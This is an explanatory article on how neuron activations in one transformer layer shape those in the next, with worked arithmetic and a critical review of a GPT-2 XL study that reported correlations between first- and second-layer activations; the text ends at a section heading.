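# How activations in one neural network layer shape token activations in the next layer

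## How a layer computes its activations from the layers before it

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers made up of neurons, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the layers after it. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a neuron as a unit that takes inputs from several other units and outputs a single number. That number is the neuron's activation. Since later neurons take earlier activations as input, a strong activation early in the network can raise a later neuron's activation, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

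Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how, depends on telling these cases apart. This takes a line of arithmetic for one neuron with a few inputs, but it is much harder for a whole language model. Researchers still study GPT-2 XL, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, because its weights are public. It has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, and nearly every neuron could affect nearly every neuron in later layers by some route.

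A language model splits text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation, for each token. A neuron can have different activations on the same word in different sentences because information moves between tokens.

### The weighted sum

Computing an activation takes two steps. The network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. It then passes the total through a fixed curve, the nonlinearity, and the result is the activation:

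z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

a = g(z)

Here the x's are the upstream activations, the w's are the weights, b is the bias and g is the nonlinearity. Training sets the weights and the bias, which then stay the same for every text, while the activations change from token to token. Without g, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

GPT-2 uses the GELU nonlinearity, which multiplies the sum z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. When z is large and positive, that probability is close to 1, so the output is close to z. The output is close to 0 when z is very negative, because the probability is then close to 0.

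Suppose three upstream neurons have activations of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 on some token. The downstream neuron has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.8 for them, and a bias of −0.5. The sum is

0.6 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.6

and GELU turns 0.6 into about 0.44. Some changes to the inputs, and what they do:

| Change | Sum | Downstream activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| First activation up by 1 | 1.2 | 1.06 |
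| Third activation up by 1 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| First and third both up by 1 | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| Bias of −4.1 instead of −0.5 | −3.0 | −0.004 |
| Bias of −4.1, first activation up by 1 | −2.4 | −0.020 |

A rise of 1 in the first activation more than doubles the output with the original bias but barely changes it with the lower bias of −3, even though the weight is the same.

### When more upstream activation means more downstream activation

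The general rule comes from the derivative of the activation with respect to one input:

∂a/∂xᵢ = wᵢ × g′(z)

The weight wᵢ is fixed, but g′(z), the slope of the curve at the current sum, depends on the token. At z = 0.6 the slope of GELU is about 0.93, so a tiny rise in the first activation raises the output by about 0.56 times as much (0.6 × 0.93). (The full rise of 1 added 0.63 because the curve steepens along the way.) At z = −3 the slope is about −0.01. A higher upstream activation therefore means a higher downstream activation only if the weight is positive, the other inputs don't change, and the sum lies outside the flat part of the curve.

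In practice, the other inputs cause most of the difficulty, because a different token changes thousands of upstream activations at once. In the table, the first and third activations rise together and the output falls from 0.44 to 0.26, although the first neuron's weight is positive and unchanged. Someone who plotted the first neuron's activation against the downstream neuron's over many such tokens would see a falling line and might well conclude that the connection inhibits.

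"Flat" is also slightly imprecise for GELU. The curve reaches its minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75, then rises back towards zero as z falls further. Below that point the slope is negative, though never below about −0.13, so raising an input with a positive weight slightly lowers the output. ReLU, an older nonlinearity that replaces every negative sum with zero, has no such dip.

Many newer models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use gated neurons, which complicate the rule further. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026) describes the version in Qwen2.5, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, passes one of them through the nonlinearity, and multiplies the two results. Every upstream neuron therefore has two weights into the same downstream neuron. A rise in the upstream neuron's activation can increase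 or decrease the product depending on the sign of the other factor, so the same connection can excite the downstream neuron on one token and inhibit it on the next.

### The residual stream and virtual weights

In the worked example each upstream neuron has its own weight into the downstream neuron. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, have no such direct connections between the neurons of successive layers. The model instead keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream, which is 1,600 numbers long in GPT-2 XL. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token, plus (in GPT-2) another for its position. Each layer then adds two things. Its attention heads add information drawn from this token and earlier ones. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which is the part that contains the neurons at issue here, adds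 the combined output of those neurons. No layer overwrites the vector, so at any depth it is a plain total:

residual stream = embeddings + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this vector as a communication channel that layers "read" from and "write" to, and researchers still use these terms. An MLP neuron reads through its input weights, which set how much each of the 1,600 numbers counts towards its sum. It writes by multiplying its output weights by its activation and adding the result to the stream, so a neuron with an activation of 2.0 adds twice its output weights.

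Multiplying one neuron's output weights by another's input weights gives the effective connection between them, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight. One more factor belongs in the product. Before each MLP, the model rescales the stream with an operation called LayerNorm, which includes a learned multiplier, or gain, for each position in the vector. Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?*, quote the definition that researchers at OpenAI used for GPT-2 XL. In words:

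virtual weight = the sum, over all positions in the stream, of (upstream output weight × LayerNorm gain × downstream input weight)

Suppose the stream has only three numbers. The upstream neuron has output weights of 0.5, −0.5 and 0, the gains are 1, 2 and 1, and the downstream neuron has input weights of 0.8, −0.2 and 0.3. Multiplying the three values at each position gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which add up to a virtual weight of 0.6, the same as the first weight in the earlier example. The third input weight has no effect on the virtual weight because the upstream neuron adds nothing in that position.

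The formula also applies when the two neurons are in non-adjacent layers. A neuron's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so "the next layer" in this literature often means any later layer. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL has virtual weights from all 300,800 MLP neurons in the 47 layers before it. Nearby layers seem to have more influence, though. When Knittel and Pfister ranked the upstream influences on each neuron, a disproportionate share of the top ones usually came from the layers just before it.

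### What the virtual weight leaves out

A downstream neuron's sum contains far more than one upstream activation times one virtual weight. Knittel and Pfister write it out in full, and in simplified notation their equation is

z = (c₁V₁ + c₂V₂ + c₃V₃ + …) / σ + b

where the c's are the activations of everything that has written to the stream on that token, including neurons, attention outputs and embeddings (which simply count as 1), the V's are the corresponding virtual weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the numbers in the stream. Dividing by σ is the other half of LayerNorm. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the stream, so Knittel and Pfister centre each output vector before multiplying, a correction that the OpenAI formula omits.

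Because LayerNorm divides by σ, the same upstream activation can contribute different amounts to a downstream neuron's input. In the three-number example, an upstream activation of 2.0 contributes 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 before LayerNorm. If σ is 2, that becomes 0.6. If other layers have added so much to the stream that σ is 4, it becomes 0.3, even though the upstream activation and both neurons' weights are unchanged. The virtual weight can include the gain, which is constant, but not σ, which depends on the text.

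Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that every component also changes σ a little, and through it the input of almost every later component. The usual shortcut is to freeze σ at the value it had on a particular text. They tested this shortcut in GPT-2 Small by estimating each attention head's direct effect on the model's score for the correct next token and comparing the estimate with an exact calculation. The average error was 49% of the average effect. They then removed LayerNorm entirely by fine-tuning, which made the model's predictions slightly worse but reduced the error to zero. They measured only the effects of attention heads on output scores, so the error for one neuron's effect on another could be smaller or larger, but the result is reason enough not to treat estimates made with a frozen σ as exact.

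Leaving out the embedding also omits a lot, at least early in the network. Knittel and Pfister kept the embeddings and only 1% of the other inputs to first-layer MLP neurons, and replaced the rest with their averages. The neurons' sums changed only mildly, so the sums in that layer depend mostly on the token itself.

For each token, an attention head computes how much weight to put on that token and each earlier one, then copies transformed versions of their streams to it in those proportions. An upstream neuron's activation on one token can therefore affect a downstream neuron on a later token. For a given head, the contribution is the upstream activation times the attention weight between the two tokens times a virtual weight that runs through the head's own matrices. With an activation of 2.0, an attention weight of 0.5 and a virtual weight of 0.4, the head adds 0.4 to the later neuron's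 sum, before the division by σ. The attention weights also depend on the stream, so an upstream neuron can change where a head attends, which a fixed product doesn't capture.

Attention can make a neuron's activations depend on the surrounding text even when no MLP comes before the neuron's layer. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

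### Features, circuits and effects

A feature is a direction, or a learned unit, in a model's activations that stands for one property of the input, such as the text being in French. Researchers often want to follow features rather than single neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated properties. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Space in the residual stream is tight. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Overlap between features also produces some virtual weights that do nothing useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by researchers at Anthropic, examines these weights directly.

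A circuit is a small set of units and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the same neuron on two different tokens as two separate parts of a circuit, which makes sense because a neuron's activation can change a lot between tokens.

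Ablation means replacing a unit's activation and seeing what changes. Zero ablation replaces it with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with the unit's average over some body of text. The choice affects the result. In the worked example, setting the first neuron to zero takes the downstream activation from 0.44 to −0.16, but if that neuron's average is 1.5, mean ablation takes it only to 0.19. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts such interventions on one scale. It uses pairs of prompts, one true and one false, and measures how far an intervention moves a unit from its value on one prompt towards its value on the other. Fully swapping one value for the other is a known distance on this scale, but the distance for zero or mean ablation depends on the data. Two studies that both ablate a neuron may therefore have changed its activation by quite different amounts on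 this scale.

Ablating units one at a time is slow, so researchers often use attribution, which estimates how much one unit contributed to another unit or to the output. The simplest version multiplies the unit's activation by the derivative. For the first neuron that gives 2.0 × 0.56, or about 1.1, while zero ablation removes only 0.60. The estimate is nearly double because it uses the slope at the current sum all the way down to zero, although GELU flattens out before then. Integrated gradients takes more computation but recovers the 0.60 in this case by averaging the derivative from 0 to 2.0.

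The direct effect of one unit on another is its influence through no other unit. The total effect is its influence along all paths. Suppose neuron A has a virtual weight of 0.6 to neuron C. A also has a virtual weight of 1.0 to neuron B, in a layer between A and C, and B has a virtual weight of −0.8 to C. Ignoring nonlinearities and LayerNorm, raising A by 1 adds 0.6 to C directly and subtracts 0.8 through B, so the total effect is −0.2. A virtual weight measures only the direct effect, so even a perfectly accurate one can have the opposite sign from the total effect.

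*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses the formal definition from the statistics of mediation, in which the direct effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes but every intermediate variable keeps its old value. In a transformer, that means holding many variables fixed. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) points out that the residual stream provides a path around every intermediate component, so holding one component fixed never blocks all the indirect routes.

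### Reading weights, correlating activations and intervening

Evidence about influence between layers comes from the weights, from activations on text, or from experiments that change an activation, and these can disagree.

Weights can be examined without running the model on any text. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compared the output weights of each neuron in GPT-2 Small with the input weights of the neurons after it, using the cosine, which measures how closely two vectors line up regardless of their length. If the directions were random, about 14 of the roughly 620 million pairs would have an absolute cosine of 0.2 or more. Wang found 140,927 such pairs. The weights don't show whether the model ever uses these connections when it processes text, and Wang describes the map as one of the channels that the weights permit, not of the traffic through them.

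Correlations between activations depend on the input text. For the most strongly aligned pairs, with a cosine of at least 0.5 in either direction, Wang found a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. Aligned neurons therefore tend to vary together, but both could be responding to the same word in the embedding. An absolute correlation also doesn't show whether the later neuron's activation rises or falls as the earlier one's rises. The same caution applies to the correlations that Pichat and colleagues report between the first two layers of GPT-2 XL.

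Interventions test cause and effect most directly, but each one tests a fairly specific causal claim. Knittel and Pfister ranked every upstream component of each MLP neuron by its squared virtual weight times the variance of its activation after LayerNorm scaling. They kept the highest-ranked components and replaced the others with their averages. With only 5% kept, the resulting sums still separated active from inactive neurons well in most layers of the GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B (above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In the middle layers, keeping a random 25% gave scores of only about 0.7 to 0.86.

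That is good evidence that a small share of the inputs is enough to determine a neuron's activation. Those inputs may not be necessary, since another set might do as well. Knittel and Pfister also held σ at its original value and did not let the changes spread through intermediate layers, so this test measured only direct effects. In a separate test, they restricted inputs in all layers at once, and moderate cuts made the models' predictions only slightly worse.

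Their comparison of scoring methods suggests that most of the information about which inputs matter is in the weights. Ranking by weights alone worked nearly as well as the full score in GPT-2 Small, Large and XL, but noticeably worse in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Ahmad and colleagues found something similar. In four models from different families, they altered the activation of one or two important upstream neurons and measured how much the contribution of 81 downstream units changed. The strength of that response had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how closely the units' weights aligned. Because the alignment score has no sign, it helps predict how strongly one unit influences another, but not whether the influence is upwards or downwards.

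## Whether activation in GPT-2 XL's first layer predicts activation in its second

In a January 2025 preprint, Pichat and colleagues looked for the effects of the weighted sum in activations on real text. They tested whether a token that strongly activates neurons in GPT-2 XL's first layer also strongly activates the second-layer neurons that those neurons feed, and reported rank correlations between .94 and .999. But almost all of these correlations compare averages over thousands of neurons, and such averages can correlate almost perfectly even when the relationship within each neuron is weak.

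Researchers number GPT-2 XL's layers from zero, so the first layer is layer 0 and the second is layer 1.

### Three effects in one sum

Pichat and colleagues work mainly at Neocognition, part of the French firm Chrysippe R&D, and describe language models with concepts from cognitive psychology. In their terms, each neuron stands for a "category" of tokens, and its activation on a token is the degree to which the token belongs to that category. They then split the weighted sum into its components and name each one.

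"Priming" is the influence of the upstream activations. The more strongly a token activates the upstream neurons, the more strongly it should activate the downstream one. "Categorical attention" is the influence of the connection weights and is unrelated to the model's attention heads. "Phasing" occurs when several upstream neurons are active on the same token, so their contributions add up.

In one of their examples of categorical attention, one upstream neuron contributes the token "manager" to a downstream neuron's category, while another contributes the names of football managers, "Wenger", "Klopp" and "Mourinho". In an example of phasing, one upstream neuron responds to weapons and another to kitchen utensils. "Knife", "mortar" and "cleaver" belong to both groups, so they receive a contribution from each neuron and should have a high activation downstream.

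These effects correspond to the terms of the formula, but they don't operate separately, because the downstream neuron receives each activation multiplied by its weight. The study uses the activations, the weights and the number of active neurons as separate measures, and never correlates the sum of the weighted activations with downstream activation.

### The analogy with priming in people

In psychology, priming means that one stimulus makes a later, related stimulus easier to process. For example, people recognise "nurse" as a word faster if they have just read "doctor". Psychologists usually measure priming by response times. One explanation for it is spreading activation, in which activity passes from one concept to related concepts in memory.

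Human priming resembles a neural network in that activity in one unit passes along a link and raises the activity of another. The analogy is otherwise weak, because human priming involves two stimuli in sequence, whereas Pichat and colleagues compare two layers' activations on a single token. A closer counterpart in GPT-2 would be an earlier word changing the activations on a later one. That influence would have to go through the attention heads, which the study leaves out.

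Another difference is that human priming had to be discovered through experiments, because "doctor" might have had no effect on "nurse". In a network, an upstream activation enters the downstream sum by construction. The open question is how much it matters compared with the other terms in the sum, and the word "priming" makes that question easy to overlook.

The other borrowed terms also fit loosely. Human attention shifts from moment to moment, whereas a trained network's weights stay the same for every text. The paper mentions the synchronised rhythms of brain regions as a partial analogy for "phasing", but GPT-2's neurons have no rhythms.

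The team has since conceded part of this. In *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) review psychological models of how people organise categories, including spreading activation, and find them "poorly suited" to artificial networks for three reasons. The models describe a fixed structure, while a network builds new categories at every layer. They assume a category has one meaning, while many neurons respond to several. They also don't account for a neuron picking up only part of what an upstream neuron responds to.

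### Data and design

The data came from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what each GPT-2 XL neuron responds to. For these explanations, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on sequences of 64 tokens and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. They released these activations and, for each neuron, lists of the tokens with the highest average activation and of the upstream and downstream neurons with the most positive and most negative virtual weights.

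OpenAI later found that it had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of GELU from the original. Its notes in *Automated interpretability*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software, give a median activation error of 0.009 for GPT-2 Small, with one activation in a thousand off by more than 0.17. If the errors in GPT-2 XL are similar, they could swap neighbouring tokens in a ranking but could hardly create a trend across a hundred tokens.

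For each of the 6,400 neurons in layer 1, Pichat and colleagues took its 100 core-tokens, the tokens with the highest average activation, and the ten layer 0 neurons with the highest virtual weights into it. Those ten are a small part of the neuron's input. It also receives input from the other 6,390 layer 0 neurons, the embeddings, and 50 attention heads, since each layer has 25 according to *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024).

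To measure priming, they ranked each layer 1 neuron's core-tokens from 1 to 100 by activation. For each token they added up its activations in the ten upstream neurons, leaving out tokens that activated none of the ten. They then averaged these totals across neurons at each rank. The value for rank 50, for example, is an average over up to 6,400 tokens, one from each neuron. Finally they calculated Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

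### The correlations

All of the reported correlations are high:

| Upstream measure | Compared with | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Total activation in the ten upstream neurons (priming) | Downstream activation rank | .94 |
| Total weight of the upstream neurons that share the core-token (categorical attention) | Downstream activation rank | .999 |
| Number of upstream neurons that share the core-token (phasing), all data together | Downstream activation | .989 |
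| The same, mean within single neurons | Downstream activation | .976 |
| Rank of the connection weight | Number of shared core-tokens | .989 |
| Rank of the connection weight | Range of the shared tokens' downstream activations | .988 |

The highest figure, .999, is probably the least informative about weights. A weight between two neurons is the same for every token, so it can't explain why "claim" activates a given neuron more than "charge" does. The measure varies between tokens only because Pichat and colleagues count an upstream neuron's weight only when the token is also one of that neuron's core-tokens. Suppose three upstream neurons have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A token scores 1.2 if it is a core-token of all three, and 0.5 if it is a core-token of only the first. The score rises mostly with the number of upstream neurons that share the token, and phasing is defined as that number.

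Comparing weight rank with shared tokens tests the role of the weights more directly. On average, the more strongly an upstream neuron connects to a downstream one, the more core-tokens the two share. The way these quantities are defined does not guarantee this pattern.

Pichat and colleagues found that strongly connected upstream neurons contribute tokens whose downstream activations cover a wider range (the last row of the table), and they conclude that strong weights help the downstream neuron discriminate between tokens. But the range may be wider simply because strong connections share more tokens, and a larger set of numbers tends to cover a wider range. Two numbers drawn at random from an interval span a third of it on average, while five span two-thirds. A fair comparison would use the same number of tokens at every weight, or a measure of spread that doesn't grow with the count.

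The correlation of .988 may be based on only ten points, one for each weight rank in the design, with each point an average over thousands of neurons. Ten points have a Spearman correlation of .988 if a single neighbouring pair is out of order.

### The regression

Pichat and colleagues also used the three measures in a linear regression to predict a core-token's activation rank. The standardized coefficients, which express each measure's contribution on a common scale, were .65 for priming, .56 for categorical attention and .86 for phasing. The r² values, the share of variation each measure accounts for, were .54, .75 and .74, respectively. They took this as a sign that the three factors contribute about equally.

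They then warned readers not to rely on it, describing the results as "illustrative only". The residuals, which are the gaps between predicted and actual ranks, failed the tests for normality and included outliers. They also suspected collinearity, meaning that the measures rise and fall together so closely that a regression can't separate their effects.

Their suspicion is surely right, because the measures overlap by construction. When several upstream neurons share a token, the regression uses the sum of their weights and the sum of their activations, so a token shared by three upstream neurons tends to score high on all three measures. The r² values add up to about 2, or 200% of the variation, so the measures must largely account for the same variation.

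The coefficients are also hard to reconcile with one another. In a regression on standardized variables, the predictions can't vary more than the outcome. If the three measures are positively correlated and have positive coefficients, the squares of the coefficients therefore can't add up to more than 1, but here they add up to 1.48. Either some of the measures are negatively correlated, which would be strange given their construction, or the coefficients don't all come from one ordinary joint regression. We therefore can't rely much on the finding that phasing has the largest coefficient.

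### How averaging inflates a correlation

The priming result has a more basic weakness, which comes from averaging over neurons before correlating. Suppose that in every neuron the true correlation between a token's rank and its upstream activation is only 0.1. In any single neuron, noise would almost hide the trend. If the noise is independent from neuron to neuron, most of it cancels in the average, while the trend, which all the neurons share, stays. For N neurons with a correlation of r each, the correlation between the averages is

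r_average = r / √(r² + (1 − r²) / N)

With r = 0.1 this gives:

| Neurons averaged | Correlation between averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | .10 |
| 100 | .71 |
| 1,000 | .95 |
| 6,400 | .99 |

The formula is for ordinary correlations, but Spearman's gives almost the same result here. A correlation of about .03 in each neuron would be enough to produce the reported .94.

The correlation after averaging can be high even when individual neurons have correlations of opposite sign. If 55% of the neurons have a correlation of +0.3 and the other 45% have −0.2, averaging the activations of all 6,400 still gives a correlation of about .99, although tokens with more upstream activation tend to have less downstream activation in nearly half of the neurons.

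The real correlations may be higher than that. Many layer 1 neurons in GPT-2 XL share upstream neurons and core-tokens, so their noise is not independent, and shared noise doesn't cancel. To reach .94 despite shared noise, the typical neuron would need a correlation above .03. The formula shows only that .94 is compatible with almost any positive value, so the figure doesn't indicate how well upstream activation predicts a single neuron's downstream activation. The paper's plot for one example neuron shows a weaker relationship than its plot for all neurons together.

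An earlier study by largely the same team found a trend that was clear when averaged across neurons but weak within single neurons. In *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) used the same 12,800 neurons to test whether neighbouring core-tokens are more similar in meaning when their activations are higher. Averaged over the 6,400 neurons of a layer, similarity rose clearly with activation rank, slowly at first and then steeply after rank 80. Within single neurons, the mean Spearman correlation was just .10 in layer 0 and .13 in layer 1, and the correlation was statistically significant in only 33% and 40% of neurons, respectively. For priming, the team reported only averages, not results for single neurons.

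### The single-neuron figures for phasing

Pichat and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each layer 1 neuron and then took the mean, so averaging over neurons can't explain the phasing result of .976. The correlation was positive for 99.45% of neurons and significant for 99.40%. This appears to be the strongest evidence in the study, though they don't state how many data points each correlation uses, and there are signs that the number is small.

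In a follow-up study, *The Process of Categorical Clipping*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) counted how many core-tokens each layer 1 neuron shares with each of its ten strongest upstream neurons. In 86% of the 64,000 pairs, the two neurons shared fewer than 6 of 100 core-tokens.

If a layer 1 neuron shares five core-tokens with each of its ten upstream neurons, that makes 50 matches, so at least half of its 100 core-tokens match no upstream neuron and tie at zero. With that many ties, Spearman's correlation can't exceed .94 even if all the other tokens are in perfect order. Leaving out the unmatched tokens probably wouldn't help, since most of the rest would tie at one.

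A mean of .976 is therefore hard to obtain from individual tokens but easy to obtain from group averages. If the team sorted a neuron's core-tokens by the number of upstream neurons that share them and then averaged the activations in each group, every neuron would have at most 11 points (from zero matches to ten), and many would have only a few. With three points, averages that rise at every step give a correlation of 1. The high share of significant results doesn't rule out this grouping, because the standard formula in SciPy, the software the team used, returns a p-value of essentially zero for three perfectly ordered points.

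The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. If phasing made no difference, about half the neurons would have a positive correlation by chance, even with three data points each, but 99.45% did. Tokens that several strong upstream neurons share tend to have higher activations downstream, but it is unclear how much higher, or how reliably this holds for a single token.

Pichat and colleagues report no comparison with shuffled or random weights for any of the effects. Without one, readers can't tell how high the correlations would be for ten upstream neurons with no special connection to the downstream one. The "control neuron" in some of their captions is just a neuron chosen as an example.

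### Selection, shared inputs and averaged contexts

The study uses only the ten largest weights, so it covers only connections that should raise downstream activation. Negative weights should lower it. Testing them would be more demanding, because any general tendency of some tokens to activate many neurons would push the correlation upward, against the prediction. OpenAI's release includes each neuron's most negative connections, so the data were available. Some neurons seem to depend mainly on these connections, which the study's design excludes. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) describes a layer 1 neuron, number 2537, whose input weights closely match a pattern in which two particular layer 0 neurons are inactive (a similarity of .91, where 1 is a perfect match).

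The calculation includes only core-tokens, which are tokens on which the downstream neuron is strongly active. The 100 core-tokens are about 0.2% of GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Within one neuron, this restriction probably weakens the correlation, since a token with little upstream activation can be on the list only if some other input compensated. But it also excludes any token that strongly activates all ten upstream neurons and leaves the downstream neuron inactive, which is the kind of token that would count against priming.

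The overlap figures give some idea of how common such failures are. In 86% of strongly connected pairs, the two neurons share fewer than 6 of their 100 core-tokens, so most of the upstream neuron's core-tokens are usually not core-tokens of the downstream neuron. Even one or two shared tokens is more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 100 tokens from the whole vocabulary would share only 0.2 on average. Pichat and colleagues interpret the low overlap as selectivity, with the downstream neuron extracting a narrow part of each upstream category. The low overlap also means that high activation upstream is, by itself, a poor guide to which tokens will activate the downstream neuron most.

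The token embedding is a likely cause of both activations, since neurons in both layers receive it as input. Suppose the embedding of "claim" adds 3.0 to a layer 1 neuron's sum, and an upstream neuron that also responds to "claim" adds 0.2. Both neurons would be active on "claim", and across many such words their activations would correlate strongly. But removing the connection between them would only lower the sum from 3.2 to 3.0.

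This is a particular danger so early in the network. Knittel and Pfister found that first-layer neurons, which are the upstream neurons in every pair here, depend mostly on the token itself. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* also finds strong similarities between token embeddings and the first layer's weights. A correlation between the two layers' activations might therefore mostly reflect that both layers are processing the same token.

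Averaging over contexts also loses information. A core-token's activation is its mean over all the passages in which the token occurs, so two neurons can share a core-token without ever being active on it at the same time. If the upstream neuron has an activation of 4 on "bank" in passages about rivers and 0 in passages about money, and the downstream neuron has the reverse, both average 2 when the passages are equally common. In the study they would look like a matching pair. Bills and colleagues found GPT-2 XL neurons that depend on context in this way. One is active on "together" only after "get", and another is active on "had" only in hypothetical sentences.

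### What the evidence supports

Pichat and colleagues call their study exploratory and repeatedly describe the results as "compatible with" their hypotheses. That wording is accurate, because the averages could result from strong priming in every neuron or from weak priming in just over half of them. The researchers also disclose the problems with the regression, and they analysed every neuron in both layers instead of picking favourable examples.

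Over the whole layer, tokens with more activation in the ten strongest upstream neurons have higher downstream ranks on average. These correlations are informative because positive weights don't guarantee them. In real text, changes in thousands of other inputs could have hidden the contribution of ten neurons.

The original paper's conclusion goes further than this by calling three factors "causal", and both 2025 follow-ups repeat the term. Upstream activations are a cause of downstream activations, because the model computes the downstream ones from them. But a correlation doesn't measure how large their effect is compared with that of the embedding or the attention heads, and the team never tested this by changing an activation.

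*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) shows why that step is worth taking. It evaluates the explanations that GPT-4 wrote of the same neurons for Bills and colleagues. It checks whether each neuron is active on the right text, then intervenes on the neuron to check whether it plays the causal role that the explanation implies. Even GPT-4's highest-confidence explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect. The explanations were of single neurons rather than connections between two, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it does show that a plausible summary of when a GPT-2 XL neuron is active may reveal little about what the neuron does.

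The team's account of priming has become more cautious. In *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring*, Pichat and colleagues write that priming alone is not enough to produce strong activation downstream, because a token usually needs support from more than one upstream neuron. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) repeats the point and adds that even priming and categorical attention together are insufficient without phasing. This fits the weighted sum well, and it suggests that activation in a single first-layer neuron predicts activation in a single second-layer neuron much more weakly than .94 implies.

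### A stricter test

A better test would use individual token occurrences from a random sample of text, which OpenAI's release includes, instead of each token's average. For each occurrence, it would multiply each of the ten upstream neurons' activations by that neuron's virtual weight and add up the results. It would then correlate this total with the downstream neuron's sum before GELU, separately for each of the 6,400 neurons. The distribution of correlations would show how many neurons fit or contradict the hypothesis.

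The same calculation with other sets of upstream neurons would supply the missing controls:

| Upstream neurons compared | If the connections cause the correlation | If shared inputs cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with the largest positive weights | Positive | Positive |
| Ten taken at random from another layer 1 neuron's list | Near zero | Near zero |
| Ten with similar core-tokens but weights near zero | Much weaker | About as strong |
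| Ten with the most negative weights | More upstream activation, lower sum | Either direction |

The control sets would use the unweighted sum of the upstream activations, because a weight near zero would remove the signal and a negative weight would flip its sign. The row for the largest weights should also use the unweighted sum when it is compared with the others. Swapping neurons between lists, a form of shuffling, would reveal any correlation that arises just because some tokens activate many neurons at once. It can't rule out the embedding as a common cause, because neurons from an unrelated list will mostly respond to different words. The set with similar core-tokens can test for this, because if neurons with almost no connection to the downstream neuron predict its activation as well as those with the largest weights do, the connection isn't responsible for the correlation.

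Researchers could compare occurrences of the same token. "Claim" has the same token embedding in every sentence, so the embedding can't explain why both neurons are more active in one sentence than in another. The occurrences should be at the same position, or the comparison should correct for the position embedding. Researchers could instead subtract the embedding's direct contribution to the downstream sum, since OpenAI's release defines token-to-neuron weights in nearly the same way as neuron-to-neuron weights. Neither method controls for the attention heads in layer 0, whose output also reaches the neurons of both layers.

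An intervention can. Researchers would change one upstream neuron's activation on one token, leave the text alone, and compare the resulting change downstream with the one that the virtual weight predicts. Suppose the virtual weight is 0.6 and σ, the LayerNorm divisor, is 2. Raising the upstream activation by 0.5 should then raise the downstream sum by

0.5 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.15

If the researchers freeze σ and the attention heads at their original values and centre the upstream neuron's output weights, the measured change must equal the prediction, because the model computes the sum by the same formula. A mismatch would only indicate a mistake in the code. The test is informative when σ and the heads can change in response. Layers 0 and 1 suit this test because only layer 1's attention heads lie between the two sets of neurons, so any gap between prediction and measurement must come from those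 heads or from the change in σ. In deeper pairs of layers, thousands of other neurons could contribute to the gap.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) has already combined weights and experiments in this way. It uses weights to identify neurons that control how strongly an attention head attends to the first token of a text, then confirms by experiment that these neurons can effectively switch the head on or off.

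The size of the change also needs to be compared with the downstream sum's normal variation. If the sum varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 1.5, and normal variation in one upstream neuron moves it by 0.15, then that neuron acting alone accounts for about 1% of the variance. Replacing all ten upstream neurons' activations with their averages would show how much they account for together. Later work on Llama 3.1 8B measures influence between neurons in a way closer to this. For GPT-2 XL's first two layers, the published correlations don't show whether the ten strongest upstream neurons account for most of a downstream neuron's activation or very little of it.

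## Which tokens carry over to neuron 121 of GPT-2 XL

Since strongly connected neurons share so few core-tokens, a token can activate an upstream neuron strongly without standing out downstream. In two follow-up papers from 2025, Pichat and colleagues looked for what distinguishes the tokens that do carry over. Their main example is neuron 121 in layer 1, where words for allegations carry over from an upstream neuron that is active on legal vocabulary in general. The tokens that carry over are clearly more alike than the ones that drop out. Most of the papers' other statistics are weaker, and several would look much the same if the upstream neuron had no effect.

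### From legal concepts to unverified assertions

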